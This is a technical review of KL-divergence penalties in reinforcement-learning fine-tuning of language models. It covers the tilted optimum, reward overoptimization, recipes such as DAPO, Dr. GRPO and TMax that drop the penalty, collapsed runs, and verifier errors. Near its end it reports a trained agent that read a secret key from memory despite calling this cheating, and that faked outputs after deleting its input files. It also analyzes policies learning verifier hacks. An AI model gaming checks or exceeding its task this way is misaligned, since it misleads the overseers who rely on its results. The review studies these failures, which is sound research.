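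At β = 0.1, the optimum under the reversed penalty is right 93% of the time, compared with 99.99% under the standard penalty, and the odd voice's share is 19% instead of 20%. The ratio between the two right answers is still 4:1. As β approaches zero, both penalties lead to the same filtered model.

The two penalties differ more when rewards are slightly unequal. With the formatting bonus of 0.01 and β = 0.001, the assistant voice appears in about 2% of responses under the reversed penalty, compared with about 0.02% under the textbook penalty. Even at 2%, it has effectively disappeared. The paper proves more generally that, for any fixed gap in reward, a small enough β lets the best-rewarded strategy take over under the reversed penalty too.

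*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of a KL penalty in RL changes the target itself. Many textbooks call one direction "mode seeking", meaning that it settles on one cluster of outcomes, and the other "mass covering", but this intuition does not carry over reliably to RL penalties. According to the paper's published version, weak penalties and equal verifiable rewards tend to produce concentrated targets in both directions. This is compatible with the 4:1 result, because preserving the reference model's ratios also preserves its imbalances. If the reference model uses one voice a million times as often as another for its right answers, the optimum does too.

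GRPO doesn't exactly fit either formula. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the policies that GRPO would no longer change and finds that they combine reward and reference differently from the exponential tilt.

### How close real training comes

These results describe the best possible policy, and training may produce a quite different one. One reason is that the network may be unable to represent π*. The identity J = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*) still holds in that case, so the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), but that policy may still be very different from π*.

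Dymetman shows this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the third token cannot depend directly on the first. The easy way to make them match is to repeat a single token. At β = 0.2, the optimized policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the other six valid sequences, which got almost none from the policy.

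Gradient ascent at small β still collapsed when Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, which allowed it to represent the filtered model, so limited capacity was not the only cause. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. A large language model is far more flexible than this toy model, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Still, it is a reason not to rely on a tiny β to keep an assistant's voice at its original frequency.

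The other obstacle is that training stops early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known test of what the penalty does in an actual run. Because human ratings are expensive, it used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold score, in place of human judgment. Smaller proxy reward models were trained on preference labels it produced, and policies were then optimized against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under RL, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b · ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the proxy.

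Gao and colleagues then varied the KL coefficient for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. A penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, as the theory predicts, because π* has the highest average reward of any policy at its distance from the reference. But the gold score at a given KL did not measurably improve. The policy followed the same gold-score curve and stopped earlier, so they describe the effect as "akin to early stopping". They turned the penalty off for the rest of their experiments.

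For the idealized natural-gradient learner, the KL penalty is exactly equivalent to early stopping. After training without a penalty for time t, the learner reaches the tilted policy for β = 1/t, so stopping at t = 10 gives the β = 0.1 column of the first table. A developer could then choose between a penalty and a shorter run purely for convenience. Real optimizers do not follow this path exactly, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their result also comes from GPT-3-era models and learned reward models, so it is not a measurement of today's reasoning models.

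The experiment also did not measure voice or character. In the second table, the policy with only the assistant voice and the one with an even split have the same reward and the same KL from the reference, so a plot of gold score against KL would put them at the same point, yet any user would notice the difference. Gao and colleagues caution that a small, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially while adding little KL. They also found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Picking the best of 60,000 uses only about 10 nats. KL alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a policy has been optimized, or in what direction.

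Some methods build the tilt formula directly into training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z.

When DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel, so it can train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *f-PO* (2024) points out that this derivation assumes the policy is already optimal, which is not guaranteed, especially early in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits DPO and its relatives, with win rates in place of gold scores, so using the exact formula for the optimum did not prevent over-optimization.

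### Rewards with extreme errors

The formula for π* requires Z to be finite, so very high rewards must become rare quickly enough among the reference model's responses. In a light-tailed reward distribution, such as the normal distribution, they become rare at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution they become rare more slowly than that, so exp(r/β) grows faster than their probability falls, Z is infinite, and no tilted optimum exists.

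*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can't rule out policies that earn high reward but are no more useful than the reference model. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a score of 10,000 to a kind of nonsense that the reference model produces once in a million responses. A policy that produces it once in a thousand gains about 10 points of average reward, and its KL from the reference is only 0.006 nats. With heavy-tailed errors, there is always a rarer response with an even larger error, so a policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little KL.

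The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove, however, that if errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's true quality, and usefulness has no upper limit, the penalized optimum becomes arbitrarily useful as β shrinks. The tails of real reward models therefore matter a great deal. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, which is little for a KL divergence of more than 13 nats.

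Light-tailed, independent errors would not cause the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold score, so it remains unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that responses with large scoring errors tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain RLHF's success.

A reward that is always 0 or 1 has no tail, so RLVR avoids this failure with or without a penalty. But the program that checks responses can still accept one that cheats, and the tilt then multiplies that response's probability by the same factor as an honest right answer's. If the reference model produces one accepted cheat for every 250 honest right answers, the penalized optimum does too, whatever the value of β.

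## Why DAPO, Dr. GRPO and later recipes removed the penalty

In theory, a very small KL penalty should barely reduce a reasoning model's accuracy. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy under the penalty at β = 0.001 solves it practically every time. DeepSeek trained R1 with that coefficient, replacing the reference model as training progressed. Yet within two months of R1's release, other teams were publishing recipes without the penalty. Some argued that it no longer had a purpose, and others found that it lowered scores.

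### DAPO: the model will move anyway

ByteDance and Tsinghua University released *DAPO* on March 17, 2025, with code and data for training a reasoning model from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Like other teams outside DeepSeek, they had struggled to reproduce R1. Their first GRPO run scored 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported from the same base model.

DAPO justifies dropping the penalty in one short paragraph. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from the initial model, and the KL penalty limits that movement. A model that learns to reason at length can move far from the initial model, so the paper concludes that "this restriction is not necessary".

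Removing the penalty is reasonable for a base model that scores close to 0% on the target exam, since there is little to gain from staying near it. But the policy's movement during training doesn't show how much movement the task requires. In principle, it requires little. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, keeping only its correct responses gives a model that always solves it and is only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats away. Training instead teaches a general habit of working longer and checking more, which changes choices at thousands of tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token response accumulates 100 nats. A penalty strict enough to prevent that could block the model from learning this habit, even though a much smaller change could solve the problem.

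DAPO's better-known changes are to other parts of GRPO. GRPO normally stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen 20% above its value at sampling time. Clip-Higher raises that limit to 28%, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise further. Dynamic sampling discards questions whose responses are all right or all wrong and draws more until the batch is full. A token-level loss gives every token equal weight, so long responses count for more. DAPO at first left responses cut off at the 20,480-token limit out of training, then added a reward deduction that grows as a response approaches that limit.

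The developers added these changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 after each.

| Recipe so far | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore cut-off responses | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual length deduction | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

No row in the table isolates the KL term. Either the plain GRPO run included the penalty and one of the later steps also removed it, or none of the runs used it. In both cases, the 20-point gain is not evidence about the penalty, although it did a great deal to popularize the whole recipe, including β = 0.

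### Dr. GRPO: no reward model to protect

Four days later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and gave a different reason for removing the penalty. In RLHF, the reward model learns from responses that the reference model wrote. Its scores become unreliable when the policy writes something very different, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. A program that checks a final answer against the correct one, such as 77, works equally well on any text. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that replacing the reward model with such a program removes the need for the penalty.

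This is a stronger argument than DAPO's because it explains what the penalty was for and why that need has passed. It holds only if the program can't be fooled, which is not always true. It also addresses only one of Lambert's two reasons for the penalty, and leaves unprotected the abilities and habits that the reward does not measure. If anything, replacing the reward model with a verifier makes that problem larger, because a verifier gives no credit for courtesy, which a reward model trained on human preferences rewards at least a little.

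Liu and colleagues add that dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation that the reference model requires. This saving can be decisive for small teams. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, removed the penalty because the policy and the reference model together did not fit on its two H100 GPUs. That is a good reason to remove the penalty, but it isn't evidence about whether the penalty improves the model.

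Dr. GRPO's own contribution is to remove two divisions from GRPO. The first divides each response's loss by its length, so each token of a wrong 10,000-token response gets a tenth of the blame of a token in a wrong 1,000-token response. The policy can therefore reduce the blame per token by making its wrong answers longer. The second divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. A question with 15 right answers out of 16 gets about twice the weight of one with 8. Without these divisions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs.

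Every run in the paper used β = 0, so the paper doesn't test the penalty either. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing it may also improve performance, and cite Open-Reasoner-Zero, which did test the penalty.

### Two teams that tested it

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model using PPO and compared runs with a KL term in the loss, a KL penalty in the reward, and neither. In the run with neither, responses grew the longest and average accuracy was highest across MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each kind of KL term slowed training and added a coefficient to tune.

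Hu and colleagues present the result as training curves, and their discussion gives no coefficients or final scores. The comparison therefore shows the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about its size or about whether a weaker penalty would have been harmless. The effect on length fits DeepSeek's argument that a penalty in PPO's reward discourages long responses.

A second set of experiments, on a Llama 3.1 model already fine-tuned on examples of long reasoning, gave a similar result, with the best configuration having no KL term in the loss. This is useful support because much of the early work used Qwen2.5, whose base models are unusually good at mathematics before any RL.

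The full 32-billion-parameter version, also trained without a penalty, slightly beat DeepSeek's model from the same base in a tenth of the training steps. It scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 against 47.0%, a difference of about a third of a problem on a 30-problem exam. The two teams used different RL algorithms and data, so we can't attribute the speed-up to the missing penalty. The result does show that a long run can remain stable without a penalty.

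In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail what a penalty does during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's outputs, in stages with progressively higher limits on response length. The first stage used β = 0.001, with the starting model as the reference. They then ran the second stage twice from the resulting checkpoint, once with β = 0.001 and once with β = 0. Both runs limited responses to 16,000 tokens and sampled 16 responses per question, and the run with a penalty used a k3 term.

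With the penalty on, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model fell rapidly toward zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 did not improve significantly. RL was undoing the drift from the first stage, and presumably some of what the model had learned there. He et al. set β = 0 in every stage for the models they released.

This is the best of the early tests because it changes only β and tracks both KL and accuracy. But it covers only one model, one coefficient and one estimator, k3, whose gradient differs from that of the textbook penalty. The reference was also a full stage out of date, so the test compares an old reference with none and does not show what a fresh one would have done.

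The policy moved away from the reference in the first stage with β at 0.001, yet the same β pulled it back in the second, which is puzzling.

### How a coefficient of 0.001 can take over

The explanation more likely lies in the gradients, which update the model at each training step. The formula for the optimum cannot explain this, because at β = 0.001 even 100 nats of drift would lower the reward by only 0.1, and GRPO-style averaging over tokens makes the penalty far smaller still. A policy that solved more problems would have scored higher even with the penalty included.

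One possible cause is questions on which every response gets the same reward. If all 16 responses in a group are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. The KL term still contributes one, because it depends only on how the policy differs from the reference. Groups of 16 are almost never unanimous when the model gets a question right half the time, but 19% are unanimous at 90% accuracy and 85% at 99%. As the model masters its training set, the penalty becomes the only source of gradient on more of the questions. If three-quarters of the groups in a batch are unanimous, the reward gradient averaged over the batch is about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, while the KL gradient is not reduced.

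He et al. warn about this effect and drop unanimous groups from their batches, as DAPO does. Unanimous groups therefore can't explain the stall in their second stage, unless they turned the filter off for the KL comparison. The effect matters more for recipes that use a penalty without a filter.

Another cause is specific to k3. The KL part of a token's gradient is proportional to β(r − 1), where r is π_ref / π_θ. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 1 in 2 and the policy now gives it 1 in 2,000. When the policy samples that token, r is 1,000, so β(r − 1) is about 1 even at β = 0.001. This is comparable to a typical advantage, such as the +1.7 and −0.6 in the earlier example. Such tokens are rare, but the Skywork runs used batches of 4,096 responses that could each be thousands of tokens long, so a batch could contain many of them. These ratios become more extreme as the policy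 moves further from an old reference.

The optimizer can also magnify a small gradient. DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and many other recipes use AdamW, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. If only the KL term is moving a parameter, lowering β from 1 to 0.001 shrinks both quantities equally, so the parameter moves about as fast as before. The coefficient matters only when the reward gradient is also moving the parameter, because it sets the KL term's relative weight.

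Much of the reward gradient is also noise from the particular responses in a batch. This noise partly cancels over many steps, while the KL penalty's pull toward a fixed reference keeps roughly the same direction. Over n steps, noise of size 1 per step adds up to about √n and a steady pull of size 0.05 adds up to 0.05n, so the pull's total is larger after 400 steps. In practice the pull weakens as the policy approaches the reference, which is consistent with a run that settles close to the reference and stays there.

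Moving the penalty into the reward does not remove the problem if the recipe keeps GRPO's normalization. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that the normalization multiplies the intended KL gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on the question. The factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%. If all 16 responses are right, their rewards differ only in the penalty, which is β times each response's log ratio. Dividing by their standard deviation, which is also proportional to β, cancels β. The penalty is then equally strong at β = 0.001 and β = 1, apart from a tiny constant that software often adds to the divisor to prevent division by zero.

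He and colleagues did not isolate any of these causes, so it is not clear which one stalled their run. Together, though, the causes show why β is a poor guide to a penalty's strength. The same small coefficient may be too weak to determine a model's voice while the reward signal is strong, but strong enough to halt learning once that signal fades. A developer who wants to know how strongly the penalty is constraining a model has to track the KL divergence itself.

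### From mathematics to agents

By 2026, developers commonly dropped the penalty when training agents, which work through many rounds of commands and results. Their reasons were mostly practical.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The team removed the KL term from its RL method for reasoning "to accelerate RL improvement", but did not report a comparison with and without it. After reasoning RL, the model went through further stages for agent tasks and general conversation. The team found that training on one objective after another can gradually erode earlier skills, so it added a final stage to recover them.

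In that stage, the model answers prompts from the earlier stages, and the checkpoint that finished the relevant stage acts as its teacher. The advantage of each token is

log( π_teacher / π_θ ).

Averaged over the model's own samples, this is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. GLM-5's training therefore dropped the KL penalty where it slowed learning, then finished with a stage to reduce the KL divergence from several earlier versions of the model. Unlike R1's approach, this lets the model drift freely while it learns, and the developers repair the damage afterward, though only for the kinds of prompts they include in that stage.

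Moonshot AI's Kimi series is a less clear-cut case. Lambert reports that its recipes from *Kimi K2* (2025) to *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, have no KL penalty and no reference policy. However, *EMA Policy Gradient* points out that Kimi models have used a squared loss which already contains a KL term. In simplified form, with the advantage A measured in units of β, the loss is

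½ ( log(π_θ / π_ref) − A )² = ½ ( log(π_θ / π_ref) )² − A · log(π_θ / π_ref) + ½A².

The middle term on the right raises the probability of responses with positive advantages, as ordinary RL does. The first term is the k2 estimator, whose average gradient on samples from the current model equals that of the standard KL penalty. A recipe can therefore apply a KL penalty without adding it as a separate term.

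However, if Kimi does not keep a frozen reference model, π_ref is presumably the recent copy of the policy that generated the samples. The term would then limit the size of each update but would not keep the model close to the assistant it started as.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington for training agents that work in a computer's command line. According to Lambert, who worked on it, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The team chose the higher reward and set β to 0.

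Ivison and colleagues had other ways to prevent collapse. They computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision and increased the group size from 8 to 32. With more reliable infrastructure for running the agents' commands, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000. Their RL algorithm also ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. With these measures, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks.

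Lambert concludes from TMax and its contemporaries that, in long agent runs, developers now worry mainly about drift from the policy that generated the samples, rather than drift from the starting model. This priority makes sense for stability, but it means that the measures replacing the KL penalty are not designed to keep the model close to its starting point, as the penalty was.

*Terminal-RSI* (October 2026), a recipe for the same kind of agent, also trains without a KL term. It derives the tilted optimum in an appendix but notes that the result does not describe its own training.

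### What the developers measured

These teams' reasons for removing the penalty concern speed, memory, accuracy, and the reliability of the reward, and their tests covered similar topics. None of them argued that the assistant's character would survive without a penalty, or that it didn't need protecting.

| Recipe | Model at the start of RL | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B base | competition mathematics |
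| Dr. GRPO (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | mathematics |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 base models | mathematics, science, general knowledge |
| Skywork-OR1 (He and colleagues) | Qwen models fine-tuned on R1's outputs | mathematics, coding |
| TMax (Ivison and colleagues) | mostly Qwen3.5 and 3.6 reasoning assistants | command-line tasks, software repair, mathematics |

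Omitting the penalty is easy to defend for the first three recipes, because they started from base models, which have no settled assistant character to protect. But some base models already behave partly like assistants. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of questions when given only the question, without the usual conversation formatting. They suspect that the pretraining data included question-and-answer text of the kind used to train chat models. A penalty for drifting from such a model would have preserved at least some of an assistant's habits.

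TMax also trained without the KL penalty, but it started from finished assistants, for which the original arguments for removing the penalty are weaker. DAPO started from a model that could hardly solve the task, so its developers had no reason to stay near it. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the assistants used in TMax, could already solve many of TMax's tasks, and its developers had deliberately trained its manner.

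Open-Reasoner-Zero comes closest to providing evidence about abilities outside the reward. After RL without a penalty, its 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 83.3% for the base model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 55.1% to 74.4%. Removing the penalty evidently did not destroy the model's general knowledge, but a multiple-choice exam can't show whether the model had become ruder or less honest.

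GLM-5's developers trained the model's manner directly, in a general RL stage after reasoning RL. This stage rewards empathy and natural style, and it uses responses by human experts as examples because training only on a model's own writing tends to make the model verbose and formulaic. The developers did not report how much of the model's good manner reasoning RL had removed.

The only check of conduct in the TMax paper is a brief search for cheating. In a cryptography task, the trained 9-billion-parameter agent read the secret key from the program's memory instead of working it out. It called this cheating in its reasoning, then argued that the instructions didn't forbid it and submitted the answer. In another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero,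 so they did not inflate the benchmark result. Ivison and colleagues did not run the same search on an agent trained with a KL penalty, so the two cases don't show whether a penalty would have made such behavior less likely.

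## Where removing the penalty causes trouble

TMax's developers gave up some stability by setting β to zero and judged the trade worthwhile. Other teams had more serious problems. Without a penalty, some runs collapsed, and in others the model got worse at tasks outside its training. These results test Liu and colleagues' argument that the KL penalty is unnecessary when a program checks the answers.

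### Collapsed runs

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images and video, to answer questions about filmed rooms, such as which object is closest to the stool. They generated the questions from 3D scans, so a program could score the answers. Some runs added a format reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. This reward collapsed during training when β, the weight on the KL penalty, was 0, but remained stable when β was 0.0001.

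A coefficient that small barely changes the objective. If the penalty made the difference, it probably worked through the gradients, as it may have done when Skywork's run stalled. The evidence is one short paragraph and one pair of curves, and Liao and colleagues suggest that the problem may be specific to visual-spatial questions. Their best models were trained without a format reward, so the collapse occurred in a setup they did not ultimately use. The penalty also did not prevent cheating. Some responses had empty reasoning tags, and after the developers added a reward for length, some were padded with extra tags.

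Stronger evidence comes from much larger models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to a trillion-parameter base model. In the first stage, they used a k3 penalty with β = 0.0001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. When they tested the penalty on a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, the reward rose steadily with it, but without it the variety of the model's outputs collapsed and the reward eventually crashed.

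The crash was partly numerical. One program generates the responses and another trains on them, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Without the penalty, this gap kept growing. The training method was also unusually aggressive. DAPO stops raising a token's probability once it has risen 28%, while Tang and colleagues let every token keep contributing and only cap its importance weight at 5. Their method learned fastest of the four algorithms they compared but was the least stable, so a more cautious algorithm might not have needed the penalty.

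They removed the penalty after the first stage. Before continuing, they fine-tuned the original base model on short, correct responses from the first-stage model, which also reset the numerical gap. The second stage, run without a penalty, raised accuracy on AIME 2026 from 88.1% to 92.5%. As the problems became harder, they also replaced the rule-based checker with a language model acting as judge. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, a fallible judge is a reason to have a penalty, but the last two RL stages had none. The penalty in this recipe was meant to stabilize early training. The run started from a base model, so there was no assistant character to protect.

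A penalty does not guarantee stability either. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a GRPO run on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Every update used fresh samples, and the KL coefficient β was 0.001, but the reward still crashed to zero around step 900. According to the paper, this happened because a KL penalty limits the average drift but not the occasional response that produces a very large update. No other coefficient was tested, and a larger one might have worked.

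Some reports of collapse "without KL" concern a different penalty from the one that keeps a model near its original version. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO got worse during training at β = 0 when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. The penalty that prevented this measured drift from the policy that had generated the samples, so the result shows that limiting each update helps, but not that staying near the original model does.

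### Losses outside the training task

Unlike a crash, a gradual loss of other abilities is easy to miss unless developers test for it. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with and without a KL penalty on 20,000 questions about images, many of them mathematical. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, the unpenalized model improved faster at first and then declined, while the penalized model improved slowly throughout. The penalized model also did consistently better on general image-understanding benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less forgetting.

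Even so, their summary scores are higher without the penalty. MathVista accuracy was 57.8% before RL, 60.5% after RL with the penalty and 64.1% after RL without it. These appear to be each run's best scores, which would not show the later decline. A developer who looked only at MathVista and kept the best checkpoint would drop the penalty without seeing its benefit.

Hong and colleagues then tried to get both benefits by weakening the penalty on hard problems. If d is the share of wrong responses in a group, they multiply β for the right responses by

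1 − exp( e · (d − 1) ).

A correct response gets 29% of the usual penalty when it is the only correct one in eight, and 91% when seven are correct. Scaling the penalty this way raised the best MathVista score to 66.1%, which suggests that a uniform penalty does the most harm on problems the model rarely solves. The exact formula mattered, since a version that reduced the penalty linearly reached only 63.5%, less than the run with no penalty. But scores within a run varied by about 2% of their average, so these gaps are not large compared with the noise.

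### Confidence as the reward

Removing the penalty is riskier when the reward is poor. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs by rewarding their confidence in their own output instead of running tests. They measured confidence in four ways. Self-certainty is how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, and token entropy is how spread out they are. Trajectory entropy uses the probability of the tokens chosen, and probability disparity uses the gap in probability between the top two candidate tokens.

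A model can easily become more confident without solving the problem. In the main experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no penalty, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. In longer runs, three of the four rewards led to the opposite failure, with responses that filled nearly the whole 8,192-token limit. The table compares the ends of these longer runs with runs that used a penalty of β = 0.005. Accuracy is measured on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

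| Reward | Accuracy, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0.005 | Tokens, β = 0 | Tokens, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% | 13.0% | 607 | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 13.9% | 12.7% | about 8,100 | 1,038 |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9% | 14.2% | about 8,000 | 1,170 |
| Probability disparity | 13.3% | 14.1% | about 8,180 | 1,170 |

The apparently large gain for self-certainty comes from comparing the penalized model at step 80 with the unpenalized one at step 200. By step 90, the unpenalized model's responses were already under 1,000 tokens, so the penalty had delayed the collapse only modestly. With the other three rewards, the penalized models ended with responses about as short as the unpenalized models' had been at step 100. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty again slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

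A better reward helped far more than the penalty did. When Jin and colleagues used real tests to score the programs, GRPO with β = 0 stayed stable, with responses of about 5,300 tokens and 15.4% accuracy at step 100. This supports a limited version of Liu and colleagues' argument, namely that a reliable check can make the penalty unnecessary for stability. Confidence rewards don't always fail, though. On Qwen3-4B, training with self-certainty as the reward reached 41.5% on the same benchmark, compared with 34.6% for real tests.

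### How far the pattern goes

The mathematics recipes that dropped the penalty had near-exact checkers, and their developers tested the models mostly on mathematics. Developers saw more harm from removing the penalty when the reward was unreliable, when training continued past the early gains, or when they tested other abilities. A long run alone need not cause trouble, since TMax trained smoothly for 1,000 steps without a penalty once its developers had fixed other sources of instability.

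Few experiments support this pattern. Apart from the 104-billion-parameter test, the models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and each team worked in one domain. Most of the comparisons seem to use a single run per setting. That is a weak basis for judging collapse, because a run can fail by chance. The only broad evaluation, on general image benchmarks, tested the model's capabilities, not its behavior toward users.

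### A verifier that makes random mistakes

Theory can help where experiments are scarce. A program that tests code may miss an unusual case, and one that checks mathematics may reject a right answer written in an unexpected form. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize such a verifier by Youden's index,

Y = (share of right responses accepted) − (share of wrong responses accepted).

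A perfect verifier has Y = 1, and one that decides by coin toss has Y = 0. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly. In their simplified model of GRPO without a penalty, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −c · (Y/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²,

where c sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything except Y is positive, so the sign of Y decides the outcome. If Y is above zero, p falls until every answer is right. If Y is below zero, p rises until every answer is wrong. Noise that leaves Y positive only slows learning.

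Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verifier's decisions. They averaged five runs for each setting. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Y | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
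| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change around Y = 0 is as sharp as the model predicts. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy verifiers with positive Y would eventually match the perfect one.

A KL penalty adds a pull toward the reference model's error rate, p_ref:

−β · p(1 − p) · [ ln( p/(1 − p) ) − ln( p_ref/(1 − p_ref) ) ].

Near p = 0 and p = 1, both this pull and the reward's push shrink toward zero, but the push shrinks faster. The pull is therefore stronger close to either extreme, so for any β above zero, training settles at an intermediate point. For the verifier with Y = 0.7, a reference model that is wrong half the time, and c = 1, the policy ends up wrong about 12% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 2% at β = 0.01. With a negative Y, the policy ends up worse than the reference but still gets some answers right.

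In this model, the penalty never gives the best result, because training without it reaches a lower error rate when Y is positive, and not training at all is better when Y is negative. The penalty is useful mainly to a developer who doesn't know that the verifier is misleading, because it limits the damage. These results are theoretical, since every experiment in the paper used β = 0.

Rad and colleagues describe the intermediate point as unique, but their equation can have two stable points when the reference model almost never succeeds. If the reference model is right once in a thousand attempts, with β = 0.01 and the same verifier, the policy is right about 95% of the time at one stable point and about 0.12% at the other. A policy that starts at the reference goes to the lower one. The reward's push is weak when right answers are rare, so even a small penalty can cancel it. Hong and colleagues'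 adaptive method relaxes the penalty in this situation.

### A verifier that can be exploited

Random grading mistakes are easier to handle because they don't consistently reward any particular wrong answer. But a test suite that omits a case accepts every program that fails only on that case, and the policy can learn to write such programs. As it does, the test suite accepts a larger share of wrong responses, and Y falls.

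Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this kind of error. Their verifier accepts every right response and also a fixed set of wrong ones, which they call hacks. They show that a KL penalty limits how much the probability of a hack can change. Under exact gradient ascent, the penalized objective never falls. A run that starts at the reference model has no penalty and an average reward of a₀, the share of responses the verifier accepts. The reward can rise to at most 1, so the penalty can never exceed 1 − a₀, which means that

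KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ (1 − a₀)/β.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack then differs from its value under the reference model by at most √(KL/2).

If the verifier accepts half of the reference model's responses and β = 10, the KL divergence stays below 0.05 nats and the hack probability can change by at most 16 percentage points. At β = 0.001, a typical value for reasoning models, the KL limit is 500 nats and the bound allows any change. For this reference model, the bound restricts the change only when β is above 0.25. A developer could use the measured KL in the bound instead, but above 2 nats the bound allows any change, and a long response can easily accumulate more than that.

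The bound also limits only the size of the change, not its direction. Suppose two situations have the same model, verifier and reference, but the outputs that are right answers in one are hacks in the other. The verifier accepts both groups in either case, so the rewards, KL and updates are the same. An update that makes hacks rarer in one situation therefore makes right answers rarer in the other. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this information can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking the loss of right answers. If the policy favors right answers over hacks more strongly than the reference does, pulling it back toward the reference makes hacks more common again.

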